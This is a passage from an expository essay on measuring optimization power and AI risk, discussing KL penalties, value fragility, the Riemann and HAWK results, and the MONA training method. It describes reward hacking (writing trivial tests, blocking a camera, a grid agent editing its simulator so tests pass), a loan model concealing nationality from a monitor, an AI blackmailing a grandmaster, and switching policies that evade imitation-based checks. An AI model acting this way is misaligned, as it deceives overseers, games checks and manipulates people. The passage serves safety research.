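The theorem also shows only that these policies exist, and training may not find them. The researchers thought it more likely that the proxy score and the divergence would both grow. A proxy with a maximum score rules out such policies, but it can introduce a different error. For example, if a stock-trading system's reward stops rising at a fixed profit, gains and losses above that level don't change its reward.

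### When the baseline is a learned imitation

So far the baseline has been something people trust. For a language model, the baseline is usually a network trained to imitate human writing, and it may do things that the people it imitates never would. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* shows that a small divergence from such a network may therefore guarantee little.

Suppose a careful operator never presses a certain button. An imitator that has watched the operator can't rule out a press, so it gives pressing the button a probability of one in 1,000. The divergence from the operator to the imitator is only 0.001 nats, so the imitation is excellent by the usual standard. A new system that copies the imitator exactly has zero divergence from the imitator but infinite divergence from the operator, because it sometimes presses the button and the operator never does.

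The paper's main theorem describes how a reward-seeking system could exploit doubts as small as one in 1,000. The theorem concerns an ideal imitator that assigns a weight to every program that might be producing the human's behavior, halving the weight for each extra binary digit in the program's length. One of these programs behaves like the human until some event happens for the first time, and from then on does whatever earns the most reward. The observations so far fit this program exactly as well as the purely human one, because the event has never happened.

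If the extra instructions take 100 binary digits, the imitator must give the switching program at least 1/2¹⁰⁰ of the weight it gives the human one. A system that follows the switching program therefore diverges from the imitator by at most 100 bits *over its whole lifetime*. That is a lot for a single choice, but over a million actions it averages at most 0.0001 bits per action. More training data hardly helps, because simple new events keep occurring even as the data removes others from the list of things that have never happened.

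#### The silent teacher

The researchers looked for a similar effect in a real language model, Mixtral. One copy played a student and another played a teacher. They trained the teacher by reinforcement learning, giving it more reward the more positive the student's replies sounded. They limited the teacher's total divergence from the original model to 10 or 20 nats per conversation.

With 20 nats of divergence, the teacher learned to say nothing. The student then said nothing either, and the scoring program reliably gave its empty replies a neutral reward of 0.5. The teacher used much of its divergence at the start, to make silence likely. Staying silent after that added little divergence, because the original model gives a high probability to a silent conversation staying silent. With 10 nats, the teacher was silent less reliably. When GPT-3.5 compared the transcripts, it chose the original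 teacher over the 20-nat one 89% of the time and over the 10-nat one 85% of the time.

A system that stays within 10 nats of a baseline can make a behavior nearly certain only if the baseline's chance of it is at least about one in 22,000. The researchers doubted that even one in 22,000 human conversations in the training data has a teacher who keeps answering a student with silence. If they are right, the teacher stayed within 10 nats of the imitator but moved more than 10 nats from the people the imitator imitates.

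Silence was about as common or more common in longer conversations with the same total limit, even though the divergence per word was lower. The paper therefore advises developers to track the total divergence rather than the average per token (a word or piece of a word). *Better Call Reward* (2026), a study of a model trained on legal questions, shows how a small logged figure can mislead. Between two early checkpoints, accuracy on 84 test questions fell from 50% to 33%, while the logged divergence never exceeded 0.008 nats. Divergences that small over whole answers could explain a change of at most about eight percentage points, so the logged figure is probably an average per token, though chance also matters in a test with so few questions.

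The theorem applies to an idealized imitator that no computer could run, and the experiment supports only part of the argument. One step is that behavior earning nearly the most reward possible is simple to describe, since a short program can search for it. Silence probably earned the most reward of any available behavior, but it is simple for a different reason, so the experiment did not confirm this step. The results were also poor rather than dangerous. The paper proposes a theoretical remedy, a *pessimistic* imitator that gives each action the lowest probability that any of its leading explanations of the human would give it. The leftover probability is its chance of asking for help. With high probability, a system that stays close to this imitator also stays at least as close to the human. Nobody yet knows how to build a practical version, and the system would sometimes have to stop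 and wait for a person.

### How much a designer would have to specify

*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) studies optimization that nothing holds back. Its agent is very capable, understands its environment, and picks whatever policy gets the highest proxy reward. The designer fixes the proxy in advance, and it depends only on outcomes, not on the actions that led to them.

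They define catastrophe by comparison with these levels of performance:

- The *contemporary value* is the best average result from a policy chosen with no information about the environment or about what the designer wants. A robot with an untrained network falls over and lies there, which is useless but does little harm.
- The *primordial value* is the best average result from optimizing a goal unrelated to the designer's. A superintelligent robot with a random goal might rearrange the world into something people could not live in.

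They consider cases in which the primordial value is near zero and the contemporary value is much higher. A catastrophe is any result below a threshold that the designer sets between the two. Their main theorem says that an agent can stay above the threshold only if the proxy contains enough information about the designer's true preferences:

information in bits ≥ D/A.

D is a two-outcome KL divergence like the one at the start of this section, with the threshold in place of a and roughly the primordial value in place of p. A is the average chance that a capable agent could bring about a given outcome if it tried, taking whichever outcome is easiest. Dividing by A accounts for the need for alternatives. If only one outcome in a million is attainable, the designer has to identify about a million acceptable outcomes before one is likely to be possible.

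With a threshold of 0.5 and 0.001 for the primordial term, D is about 4 bits. If A is one in a million, the proxy must contain at least 4 million bits, which is only half a megabyte. If A is one in a billion, it needs half a gigabyte. Marklund and colleagues expect the true requirement to be far larger. For a coding agent, an outcome is a whole history of requests, data and logs, which might take terabytes to specify, and the designer might need millions or billions of them. But if acceptable histories are common, picking out *some* acceptable history takes much less information than writing out an exact one. The theorem makes safe specification hopeless only if acceptable histories are extraordinarily rare or each one is extraordinarily hard to bring about.

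The theorem also assumes that learning the value of one outcome reveals nothing about the value of any other, but in practice anyone who dislikes one blackout will dislike a similar one. An extended version allows groups of outcomes that share the same value, and the paper argues that the requirement can remain just as large when similar outcomes are equally attainable. It leaves more realistic kinds of generalization to future work.

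They also imagine a coding agent that manages a power grid and earns reward for causing few outages and passing simulated safety tests. Most outages happen because equipment shuts itself down when a sensor reading crosses a safety limit, so the agent loosens the limits. It then edits the simulator so its code still passes the tests. A designer could forbid both tricks after noticing them, but could not list every such trick in advance.

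#### The right amount of capability

The result changes if the agent is limited to maximizing its proxy reward minus a penalty for KL divergence from a harmless, uninformed baseline. Then, however little information the designer can supply, some proxy and penalty strength give an outcome better than the contemporary value. Marklund's group calls this Goldilocks' Law. It requires only that some of the best uninformed policies sometimes turn out better than others.

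The law does not include a method for finding the right penalty or predicting how large the improvement will be. Neither theorem covers systems that learn about people's preferences as they go. The theorems also don't establish what happens when a trained system no longer optimizes a fixed reward once people use it, which is how developers deploy many current models.

### One wrong value out of four

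Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026), in *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment*, ask how small an error in a system's values can be and still lead to the worst possible result. They represent optimizing power by a number k. At k = 0, each possible state of the world has its starting probability. As k increases, the average value of the system's own goal never falls, and as k grows without limit, the probability concentrates on the states the system values most. One way to meet these conditions is to multiply each state's starting probability by e^(k × value) and rescale the results to add up to one.

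A system's values are *catastrophic* if every optimizer of this kind, from every starting point, drives human value to its minimum as k grows without limit.

In their railway example, a system controls two switches as two trains approach a junction. People want both trains to go straight. Diverting only one causes a delay, and diverting both makes them crash.

| Result | Value to people | Value to the system |
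|---|---|---|
| Both go straight | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Only train 2 turns | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Only train 1 turns | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Both turn and crash | 0.0 | 1.0 |

The system is right about three results out of four, so it passes the designers' test if that test allows a system's values to be wrong about a quarter of the states.

The danger appears only with enough optimizing power. Suppose a crash initially has a one in 1,000 chance and the other results are equally likely.

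| Optimizing power k | Chance of a crash | Average value to people |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1% | 0.67 |
| 10 | 0.7% | 0.87 |
| 50 | 31% | 0.62 |
| 100 | 98.5% | 0.01 |

At k = 10, the system is clearly better than no system, and someone who tested it only at that level might approve it. The result at k = 100 comes from the same values and method. A system with the correct values would make the best result nearly certain at k = 100, so k doesn't measure how dangerous a system is.

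Cross and colleagues prove that whenever people consider no state perfect and do not value all states equally, a system can have catastrophic values while being wrong about only one state. Ten switches have 1,024 states, so a test would have to allow no errors in any of them to rule out catastrophic values. If people consider some states perfect, catastrophic values require the system to be wrong about all of those and at least one more, so designers have more room for error. In a world that varies continuously, a system with catastrophic values can pass any such test, however strict, because it can overvalue just the worst state and an arbitrarily small region around it.

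The group also considers systems whose objectives include everything people value but weight those things differently. A restaurant system's objective might include both the number of meals and customer satisfaction, and the system might still serve as many cheap meals as it can, regardless of satisfaction. The result depends on which compromises are possible. Different weights do limited damage if people would be fairly happy with every option that can't be improved in one respect without a loss in another.

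These theorems prove that catastrophic values can pass a test, not that training is likely to produce them. The authors call the narrow spike of value in their continuous example unnatural, and expect the most natural values that pass a strict test to be good. Estimating the danger would require a probability for each set of values that training might produce, which their model doesn't include. The definition of catastrophe also covers only the limit of unlimited power, so it doesn't specify the k at which a system with slightly wrong values stops being useful and becomes dangerous.

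## Whether danger follows the amount of optimization or what it is aimed at

Yudkowsky's *Measuring Optimization Power* describes a switch that determines whether the world survives, and nobody knows which position it is in. Someone who forces it into the safe position turns an even chance into a certainty, which scores log₂ 2 = 1 bit. Someone who wants to end the world and forces it the other way also scores 1 bit, as does someone who makes sure a desk lamp is on. The clinic's best plan scores 10 bits, although much less depends on it than on the switch.

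Yudkowsky was making the physical point that fixing the switch moves one bit of entropy somewhere else, such as into a photon of waste heat. People care a great deal about the switch and not at all about the photon, but a score based only on a ranking can't reflect how much they care.

A defender of the measure could object that somebody had to build such a switch by connecting one small part to everything else, so ending the world takes far more than one bit if the baseline is a world without the switch. But a plan starts from the world as it is, which already contains things with a lot of leverage, such as the gates of a large dam. A plan that uses one of these needs only the few bits that remain.

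### The proof of the Riemann hypothesis

Outputs at the other extreme take an enormous search and threaten nobody. One example is a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released the proof, found with the company's AI, Claude, on November 20, 2026. According to Techno-Science's *An AI solves the Riemann hypothesis* (2026), the work took about six weeks and filled 175,187 files with 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. The communities that maintain Lean and its mathematical library certified the proof as correct the next day, in a statement quoted in Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

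Figures from two other projects suggest how large such searches can be. In August 2026 an unreleased Claude model raised from 41.6% to 67.2% the share of the Riemann zeta function's nontrivial zeros proved to lie where Riemann predicted. It tried 650 unsuccessful ideas and wrote 31 million tokens, according to Channel Insider's *Unreleased Claude Model Makes Breakthrough on 167-Year-Old Math Problem*. The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes its Navier-Stokes proof* reports that OpenAI ran about 10,000 AI agents for 88 hours to produce a proof about the equations of fluid flow, and that the agents wrote around 130 billion tokens. These figures measure effort rather than bits of optimization, but both searches were large and neither result is dangerous.

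#### Does the shorter proof embody less optimization?

On November 25, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic published two shorter versions, also written with Claude, that prove the same results as the original. Techno-Science's *Riemann hypothesis* (2026) gives their lengths as about 300,000 lines for a readable version and 76,000 for a compact one.

Alpöge had not tried to keep the original short. Business Standard's *Riemann puzzle* quotes him describing the code as "full of garbage obviously, but compiles". Even so, automatically deleting unused code removed only about 8% of it, according to ITHome's *黎曼猜想 AI 证明代码暴砍 99.5%*. Sernau cut much more by writing out the definitions in full, simplifying the long, flat proof that resulted, and condensing it again. Some parts needed completely new arguments.

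Whether the compact version embodies less optimization depends on the preference ordering. If all that matters is whether a text proves the hypothesis, the two versions get the same score. If shorter proofs are better, the compact version gets the higher score. More work also went into the compact version, since Sernau's group started from the result of Alpöge's search.

The score also depends on the baseline. Suppose each line takes 100 binary digits to write, so that the original has 1.7 billion digits and the compact version 7.6 million. Under a baseline where each extra digit halves a text's probability, the compact version has a probability of about 1 in 2^7,600,000. The chance of getting *some* proof is at least that high, so merely proving the hypothesis scores at most about 7.6 million bits. Before November 25, the same reasoning gave a limit of 1.7 billion bits. The limit for the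 original therefore fell by more than 99% in five days, although its text stayed the same.

Using programs as the baseline lowers the limit again. A program could go through every possible Lean text, from shortest to longest, and stop at the first one that proves the hypothesis. The program would probably be less than a million bits long, so a proof would score less than that. It would also run for an unimaginably long time, which logical depth is meant to measure and a count of bits leaves out.

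An explanation of the main idea for a specialist is shorter still. Root.cz's *Důkaz Riemannovy hypotézy zkrácen o 99,6 %* reports that the mathematician Michael Rubinstein explained the core argument in 15 steps, while two detailed expositions are 1,155 and 1,687 pages long. None of these differences in length or score makes one version more dangerous than another.

### The attack on HAWK

Another mathematical result from 2026 could have done serious harm in different circumstances. HAWK is a method for signing digital messages, designed to resist attacks by future quantum computers. In July, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) announced an attack that significantly weakened it. The attack cut HAWK's security strength by about half, according to Samaa TV's *Anthropic AI helps uncover fatal flaw in quantum-resistant HAWK algorithm*. Claude Mythos Preview worked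 on the attack semi-autonomously for about 60 hours, and the work cost roughly $100,000.

The attack harmed no users, because HAWK was still experimental. The US standards agency was evaluating it, and its developers withdrew it after the announcement. Doubling the key size would have made up for the weakness but left HAWK less efficient than its competitors.

Suppose banks and governments had adopted HAWK two years earlier. The same search could have produced the same description of the attack, and a criminal might have used it to forge signatures. The difference in harm would have come entirely from where people were using HAWK, which nobody could work out from the number of bits.

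The example also makes it harder to judge danger by a search's aim. The immediate aim was to break a security system, which sounds destructive, but success kept a weak method from becoming a standard.

### Ngo's list of tasks

Ngo had raised the question of which tasks are dangerous in the comments on *What’s Up With Confusingly Pervasive Goal Directedness?*. Ngo replaced that essay's example, curing cancer, with other goals and asked whether the argument about dangerous plans still worked:

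| Task | Does the argument work, according to Ngo? |
|---|---|
| Beat a chess grandmaster | Clearly not |
| Write a poem as good as Shakespeare's | Very likely not |
| Prove the Riemann hypothesis | Probably not |
| Found a billion-dollar company | Open question |
| Cure cancer | Open question |
| Found a ten-trillion-dollar company | Open question |
| Take over the United States | Open question |
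| Solve the problem of aligning AI | Open question |
| Take over the galaxy | Yes, for the sake of argument |

The argument has the same structure in every row, so Ngo asked what makes curing cancer different from winning at chess. A commenter answered that safety depends on how easy a task is and how isolated it is from the real world. The Riemann hypothesis is hard but isolated, so a safe system could probably prove it, whereas founding a large company is hard and closely tied to the real world. Ngo thought this made sense, but asked why the danger should start at that level and not at tasks half as hard or ten times as hard.

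Ngo's guess about the Riemann hypothesis looks right so far. People have now proved it, and as far as the published accounts show, doing so did not require an AI that seized resources or deceived anyone. That is evidence against the idea that every sufficiently hard intellectual problem requires a dangerous plan. It is much weaker evidence about the tasks further down the list, which involve people who can resist or compete.

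Ngo also hoped that the first AIs to make major scientific discoveries would be comparatively bad at taking over the world. The proof doesn't settle whether they will be. Claude is not a specialized theorem prover, and a model of the same name found the attack on HAWK four months earlier. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) quotes Yudkowsky comparing the proof to a company's announcement that it has made a million tons of 15% enriched uranium. Weapons-grade uranium is enriched to about 90%, so the product isn't immediately deadly, but the production line might soon make something that is. Yudkowsky expects the methods behind the proof to work for anything people can reliably test, including making AI better at building AI.

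Both judgments can be right, because Ngo was asking what it takes to produce a proof and Yudkowsky was asking what else the same methods could produce. A system that produces a harmless proof may still be able to produce something dangerous.

The proof also showed how poorly people can judge which tasks an AI can do. According to Yudkowsky, forecasters still expected a proof around 2035 one week earlier. Thirty-five days before the announcement, the mathematician Terence Tao had suggested "maybe 2050". A safety rule that relied on a task seeming too hard for current systems would have failed here, though harmlessly.

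### Veedrac's case against very good answers

The forum user Veedrac put the opposing view in *Optimality is the tiger, and agents are its teeth* (2022). In the essay, a developer uses a language model that has no wants and no memory between answers, and can do only about ten seconds' worth of human thinking for each answer. The developer asks how to get a lot of paperclips by tomorrow, and the model suggests buying them online. When the developer asks for a better way, the model writes a script of fewer than ten lines. The script would prompt the model for ideas and for code to carry out each one, then run the code.

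In the story, the developer doesn't run the script, but Veedrac imagines what might happen if the developer did. The script might crash, or place a large number of useless orders. But some copies of the model might detect that their efforts were badly coordinated and write programs to fix that. Those programs could improve further programs, until the whole collection was pursuing paperclips far more skillfully than any single answer from the model.

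The model proposed the script because it was an effective answer that the model could easily reach. Nobody had trained the model to build such a system, and it had no hidden goal of doing so. Veedrac argues that "a line of text can end the world" because being extremely good at general tasks puts dangerous things within reach, and agents are merely the most effective of those things.

Forbidding the model to call itself wouldn't help much, since it could suggest calling a different model. If the developer asks only for advice on running a paperclip factory, the best advice might be to invent self-replicating machines. The factory would then contain equipment that could kill everyone if somebody sent it the wrong instructions. An AI working toward a harmless goal would have built something like Yudkowsky's switch, and misusing it would take very little further selection. Veedrac sees a precedent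 in human history, since people didn't discover DNA or study physics in order to end the human race, yet both kinds of knowledge led to ways of doing so.

This is a serious problem for measuring danger in bits. The script is under 5,000 binary digits long, more than a thousand times shorter than the compact Riemann proof by the estimate above. Under a baseline that favors short texts, the script would score far lower than the proof could.

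Veedrac's story is a thought experiment, but some of the technology in it now exists. The Claude model that worked on Riemann's problem in August coordinated about 60 copies or assistants, and OpenAI's fluid-flow project used thousands. Both projects produced mathematics, so a model that directs many other models isn't disastrous in itself. The developers gave these systems a narrow target and a way to check success, while the paperclip script could try anything its author thought of.

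### Are most highly optimized outputs harmless?

In the comments on Veedrac's essay, one reader argued that most extremely optimized outputs are benign. Measuring a piece of wood as precisely as possible, to the nearest atom, might require dangerous equipment, but the output is just a number on paper. On this view, the danger comes from the act of optimizing rather than the output.

The number can still score highly. If a plank is about a meter long and an atom is about a ten-billionth of a meter wide, the measurement picks out one of roughly ten billion values, which is about 33 bits, compared with 1 bit for the switch.

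Another reader objected to the word "most", arguing that for most features people know how to ask for, an object with an extreme amount of that feature would be dangerous. Veedrac replied that the danger depends on the breadth of the domain, meaning the range of things the answer can be. Measuring a plank and finding the root of an equation by a standard method are both safe because the answer can only be a number. But if someone asks for the shortest *program* that would get the plank measured, the answer could act on the world, with no limit on what it does along the way.

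Veedrac also gave the example of a baseball optimized for speed. A baseball moving at 90% of the speed of light has about as much energy as a four-megaton bomb. Speed is the only goal, but an extreme speed also produces extreme heat and radiation.

A third reader tried to turn this into a general rule. Human life depends on keeping many quantities, such as temperature and the oxygen in the air, within narrow limits. The reader argued that hitting any target extremely precisely pushes something far from its usual value, so if the world still looks normal, nobody has optimized very hard.

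The rule fails for some kinds of selection. Suppose a cook makes a million dumplings and keeps the one closest to one kilogram. Keeping one in a million represents about 20 bits, but it changes the world very little. Veedrac also accepted that a dumpling of exactly one kilogram would be harmless. The rule is more convincing for the baseball, because no ordinary throw comes near the speed of light. Reaching a target beyond everything the baseline produces takes new methods, which may have large side effects.

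#### Armstrong's objection

Stuart Armstrong questioned the link between bits of optimization and danger ten years before Veedrac. In *How to measure optimisation power* (2012), he imagined an AI whose solution is ten thousand bits harder to find than the human one but only slightly better, and he thought this AI was "not one to fear".

Some readers replied that the problem, not the AI, determines how much improvement is possible. Suppose solutions have values from 0 to 1, and half of them are worth at least 0.99. One bit of selection is enough to get one of these, and another 100 bits can add at most 0.01 to the value. With Yudkowsky's switch, a single bit is enough to go from the worst outcome to the best.

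Armstrong's remark is sound if "better" includes everything people care about. If "better" refers only to the AI's goal, a slightly better solution can be much more harmful. A clinic plan might save one minute by taking the region's only ambulance. A small advantage can also decide a contest, as when a missile gets through because it is slightly faster than the defenses.

Two problems can have equal scores even when one is much harder to solve. One reader compared two puzzles whose answers are equally rare. The first is a subtraction, which any pocket calculator can do. The second asks for values that make a long logical formula true, and no known method for this is always fast. An AI that could quickly solve every problem of the second kind would be enormously powerful.

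Armstrong suggested instead measuring how far a result moves the world from the status quo. That would distinguish the desk lamp from the switch, but a cure for cancer would also move the world a long way. And if the switch is already set to end the world, the status quo is the disaster, so preventing it would score high.

### Measuring breadth and contact with the world

Veedrac and the commenters who defended isolated tasks both think that hard optimization is safer when the possible answers are limited and cut off from the rest of the world. It would help to measure these two properties as well as the amount of optimization.

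The simplest measure of breadth is the number of possible outputs, but it puts the examples in the wrong order. The plank's length takes about 33 binary digits to write, the paperclip script fewer than 5,000, and the compact Riemann proof several million. Even though the script is the dangerous one, the proof belongs to by far the largest set of possible texts.

A better measure would count the different *effects* an output can have. One reply to Ngo's list illustrates why. A chess program that can only choose among 30 legal moves has to win on the board. An AI that can tell its user anything might suggest asking the grandmaster about a recent trip to Madrid, hinting that it knows about an affair there. The frightened grandmaster then loses on purpose. Both systems aim to win, but the second can do it by influencing people.

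Mutual information can measure this kind of contact. Touchette and Lloyd used it to measure what a controller knows about its surroundings, and it can also measure how strongly the world's later state depends on the output. If a sealed computer checks a proof and reports only "valid" or "invalid", at most 1 bit gets out, even if the proof has 17 million lines.

The switch shows the limit of that approach, since 1 bit is enough to end the world if it controls the right thing. So contact has to include how much harm the output could do, not only how much information gets through. Let μ be the average harm under the baseline and H the harm from the worst possible output. If a process makes no output more than 2ᵇ times as likely as the baseline does, the quantilizer argument gives

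expected harm ≤ the smaller of 2ᵇ × μ and H.

The second limit holds because an average can't exceed the worst case. The first limit rises with selection and reaches H at log₂(H/μ) bits. In each row of the table, H is 1 for the harm described.

| Harm | Chance under the baseline | Bits that could make it certain |
|---|---|---|
| The switch ends the world | 1/2 | 1 |
| A clinic plan takes the ambulance off duty | 1/4 | 2 |
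| A plan causes a one-in-a-million disaster | 1/1,000,000 | 20 |
| A number for a plank's length kills someone | 0 | No number would |

The bits measure how quickly selection could make a harm likely, but not how severe that harm would be, which could range from a missing ambulance to the end of the world. Restricting what an output can affect lowers H directly. If H is close to zero, the developer doesn't need to limit how hard the system searches, which makes isolated mathematical problems attractive.

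H is the hard part to estimate, since it depends on everyone and everything that might use the output. Even a proof is less isolated than it seems, because Lean files are computer code and nobody could read all 17 million lines. The people who checked the proof had to create some of the isolation themselves. Mint reports that they ran their tests on an inert copy, so that any malicious code in the original files couldn't affect them.

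The danger can also change over time. If someone had found the attack on HAWK and kept it secret, the file would have been harmless for as long as HAWK stayed experimental. It would have become dangerous when a bank started using HAWK, even with no further search.

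## Whether many small selections add up to one large one

Suppose someone wants a plan that would decide a contest with a rival, and splits the work into 20 steps. At each step, an AI writes eight proposals and the person keeps the best one. The person gives the AI one step at a time and never tells it the final aim.

Keeping the best of eight proposals makes any given proposal at most eight times as likely as before, so each step involves at most log₂ 8 = 3 bits of selection. But these factors multiply. Over the project's 20 steps, a particular sequence of proposals can become 8²⁰ times as likely, which is about a billion billion, or 60 bits. Someone would have to compare about a billion billion complete plans to apply that much selection to them directly, while a person working step by step reads 160 proposals.

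The total for the project is at most 60 bits. If the proposals are rarely identical, the usual best-of-n formula gives a KL divergence of about 1.7 bits per step, or 35 bits in total.

A limit on each AI task therefore does little to limit the whole plan. To keep the plan within 10 bits, each of the 20 steps could use only half a bit, so selection could make no proposal more than 1.41 times as likely as it would be without selection. Even picking the better of two proposals at every step could use 20 bits.

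### When the bits add

The bits add up fully when the steps are independent and the person makes the best choice for the same aim at each one. Suppose a plan has 20 steps, each with eight fixed options worth 1 to 8 points, and the person wants the highest total. Taking the best option every time produces the best of all 8²⁰ plans, which scores 60 bits, or 3 for each step.

If any step takes less than the best option, the whole plan scores fewer bits than its steps do when scored separately and added. Suppose a plan has two steps, each with eight options worth 1 to 8 points. Choosing the option worth 8 scores 3 bits, and choosing the one worth 5 scores 1 bit, since half the options are worth at least 5. But 10 of the 64 possible pairs are worth at least the same total of 13 points, so the pair scores log₂(64/10) = 2.7 bits instead of 4. The separate scores leave out pairs such as 6 and 7,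 where a better second step makes up for a worse first one.

The 2023 impossibility result about measures of optimization covers only single choices. The theorists who proved it thought it natural to require that the scores of independent events add, as bits of information do, but they left open how to state this requirement for a sequence of choices.

Repeating the same choice adds very little selection. If all 20 rounds produce new drafts of one document and the person keeps the best draft overall, that draft is the best of 160, which is at most 7.3 bits of selection.

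Selections at different steps can also offset each other. Suppose the points measure speed, and the person picks the fastest option at ten steps and the cheapest, which is always the slowest, at the other ten. The total is 10 × 8 + 10 × 1 = 90 points, the average for a random plan, so the plan scores only about 1 bit for speed. A process that always makes these 20 choices still has a KL divergence of 60 bits from a random pick.

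### Who supplied the optimization

In the original example, the AI writes proposals without knowing the aim, so nearly all the steering toward that aim comes from the person. Someone with the opposite aim could build a very different plan from the same 160 proposals. If the AI also scores the proposals, it supplies some or all of the selection.

| How eight proposals become one | AI's share over 20 steps | Person's share |
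|---|---|---|
| The person chooses among all eight | 0 bits | 60 bits |
| The AI shortlists two and the person chooses | 40 bits | 20 bits |
| The AI ranks them and the person accepts the first | 60 bits | 0 bits |

In the last case the person has only stated the aim.

An AI that only writes proposals can still steer a project by leaving out options. Suppose a quarter of the sensible options at each step use a certain contractor, but all eight of the AI's proposals do. The person can choose any of the eight but can't avoid the contractor by doing so. The AI has therefore contributed 2 bits per step toward that contractor, or 40 bits over a project of 20 steps.

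A count of proposals also misses the selection that happened during the AI's training, as it does for any amortized system. Suppose an untrained writer would produce a workable proposal once in 1,000 tries and the trained model does so half the time. Training has then made workable proposals 500 times as likely, which is about 9 bits per step, or 180 bits over 20 steps. That is three times the most that the person can add. The selection in training favors competent work in general, so it would have helped with a rival's plan just as much. But it matters a great deal to whether the person could have managed without the AI.

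An AI can also influence the choice itself. *Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler, 2019) distinguishes advice optimized to produce results from advice optimized to produce results *if the client follows it*. Suppose one plan works 90% of the time, but only half of clients would accept it. Another works 60% of the time, but a persuasive pitch would get 95% of clients to accept it. The first would succeed for 45% of clients and the second for 57%, so a system rewarded for results would recommend the worse plan. A system scored only on what happens after acceptance would recommend the better one and gain nothing from persuasion. Drexler warns that competition may favor the persuasive system anyway, because developers profit from advice that people like.

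### Two limits on harm

How much 20 small selections can raise the risk depends on what someone knows about the baseline.

Suppose that from *every state the project can reach*, a single proposal has at most a one in a million chance of causing a disaster. By the union bound, the best of eight has at most an eight in a million chance. Adding up the 20 steps gives

20 × 8 × 1/1,000,000 = 0.00016, or 0.016%.

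Now suppose we know only that *complete plans* end in disaster one time in a million when the person takes the first proposal at every step. Selection can make a complete plan up to 8²⁰ times as likely, so the limit becomes

8²⁰ × 1/1,000,000 ≈ 1,000,000,000,000.

A probability can't exceed 1, so this limit rules nothing out. It would guarantee 0.016% only if the baseline chance of disaster were about one in 7 × 10²¹.

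The gap between the two limits matters when harm comes from a combination of steps. For example, a chemical plant might have 20 parts, each of which can have a safety margin, and any one margin is enough to prevent an explosion. Half of all proposals for a part leave out the margin, which makes them cheaper, and the person always prefers a cheaper proposal.

Without selection, the chance that all 20 margins are missing is 1/2²⁰, or about one in a million. With selection, each set of eight proposals includes at least one without a margin 255 times out of 256. The chance that the person ends up with no margins is then (255/256)²⁰, or 92%, even though nobody wanted an explosion and the AI had no plan to cause one.

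The first limit doesn't apply here because its condition fails. Once 19 margins are missing, the next proposal has a 50% chance of completing the disaster. Tests on ordinary projects would rarely reveal this, since only about two unselected projects in a million get that far. A reviewer who looks at each proposal separately will also miss it. The reviewer has to count the margins left in the whole design so far.

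### Training that looks one step ahead

In the example, the AI gains nothing from setting up a later step. Ordinary reinforcement learning removes that protection because it rewards an action partly for the later rewards it makes possible. A system can then learn a strategy whose separate steps look harmless. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) tested a training method meant to prevent this, called Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval (MONA).

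Their method scores each action by its immediate reward plus an *approval* score, an overseer's forecast of how useful the action will be later. Training ignores all later rewards, so any long-term planning it encourages has to make sense to the overseer. They proved that this gives the system no incentive to influence later states or rewards. The system can still gain by making its current action look better than it is.

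The researchers compared the method with ordinary reinforcement learning in three settings. In the two settings with language models, they used the same rewards for both methods.

In the first, a language model wrote tests for a programming problem and then a program to pass them. The tests were rewarded for being correct but, by design, not for being thorough. On a list-sorting problem, the ordinarily trained model wrote the same test ten times, using an already sorted list, and then wrote a program that returned the list unchanged. The MONA model earned less measured reward but did better on separate, high-quality tests.

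In the second, a model summarized a loan application and then made a decision from its summary alone. In the invented data, the correct decision matched the applicant's nationality every time and cash flow 70% of the time. A monitor penalized any mention of nationality. Correct decisions earned 1 point and wrong ones lost 1, so a model that ignored nationality could average at most 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4. The ordinarily trained model scored higher by describing similar finances more negatively for some nationalities. Changing only the nationality on the form sharply lowered its score. The MONA model scored about 0.4, and the same change made little difference to its score.

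The monitor may not have caused the concealment. In one run the researchers accidentally rewarded mentions of nationality, and the ordinarily trained model still hid nationality in its tone. The researchers suspect the model already tended not to mention nationality before this training.

The third setting, Camera Dropbox, was a small simulated grid where a system was supposed to push one box into a hole. A camera ended the task when it detected a box going in. Ordinary training produced a system that blocked the camera with one box and then pushed in both, while the MONA system pushed in only one. The cheating returned when the researchers had training take more future steps into account.

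It also returned in the loan setting when approval depended on outcomes. The researchers had a frozen model make a decision from each summary and used the result as the approval score. The system learned to signal nationality to the frozen model.

#### What it costs and what it leaves open

MONA almost always earns less measured reward than full optimization, and it gives up good strategies that the overseer can't understand. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of AlphaGo's "Move 37", which baffled experts before they recognized it as brilliant. Farquhar and colleagues don't recommend MONA for current systems, but it can still outperform imitation. If approval equals an expert's true prospects after each action, a perfectly trained MONA system does at least as well as the expert.

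The method also requires steps small enough that no single one can do unacceptable harm, but the chemical plant shows that this isn't sufficient. In a blog post also called *MONA*, Farquhar, Lindner and Shah concede that a path to disaster might look best to people at every step.

In a 2025 interview, AXRP host Daniel Filan asked David Lindner why a reward for correctness would discourage trivial tests, since they are still correct. Lindner answered that the language model grading the tests probably also gave thorough ones higher scores, and that the team had not tried rewarding correctness alone. The good result may therefore be partly due to how the grader scored thoroughness, as well as to the method.

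Filan's other doubt came from an argument by Ngo. An overseer who approves the first paragraph of a book is imagining how the book will turn out. If the overseer imagines a bestseller and doesn't see that it will be propaganda, the approval score rewards the first step of a bad long-term plan. The small selections then still add up, because of the overseer's mistake.

A practical version would probably need a trained model to provide the approval. Heath (2026), in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, tried this in the grid setting. In the original project's published data, ordinary training led to cheating 91.5% of the time, while MONA with an ideal overseer never cheated and did the task as intended 99.9% of the time. Heath's best system with a trained overseer never cheated either, but it did the task as intended only 11.9% of the time. It was trained for 1,536 steps, compared with about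 a million in the original, and a system that usually fails has few chances to cheat. The experiment therefore does not show whether a trained overseer would remain safe once the system became competent.

### Planning through separate services

Drexler wants a similar separation to come from how people organize the work. The building blocks are AI services, defined on the forum LessWrong as systems that deliver bounded results for a task using bounded resources in bounded time.

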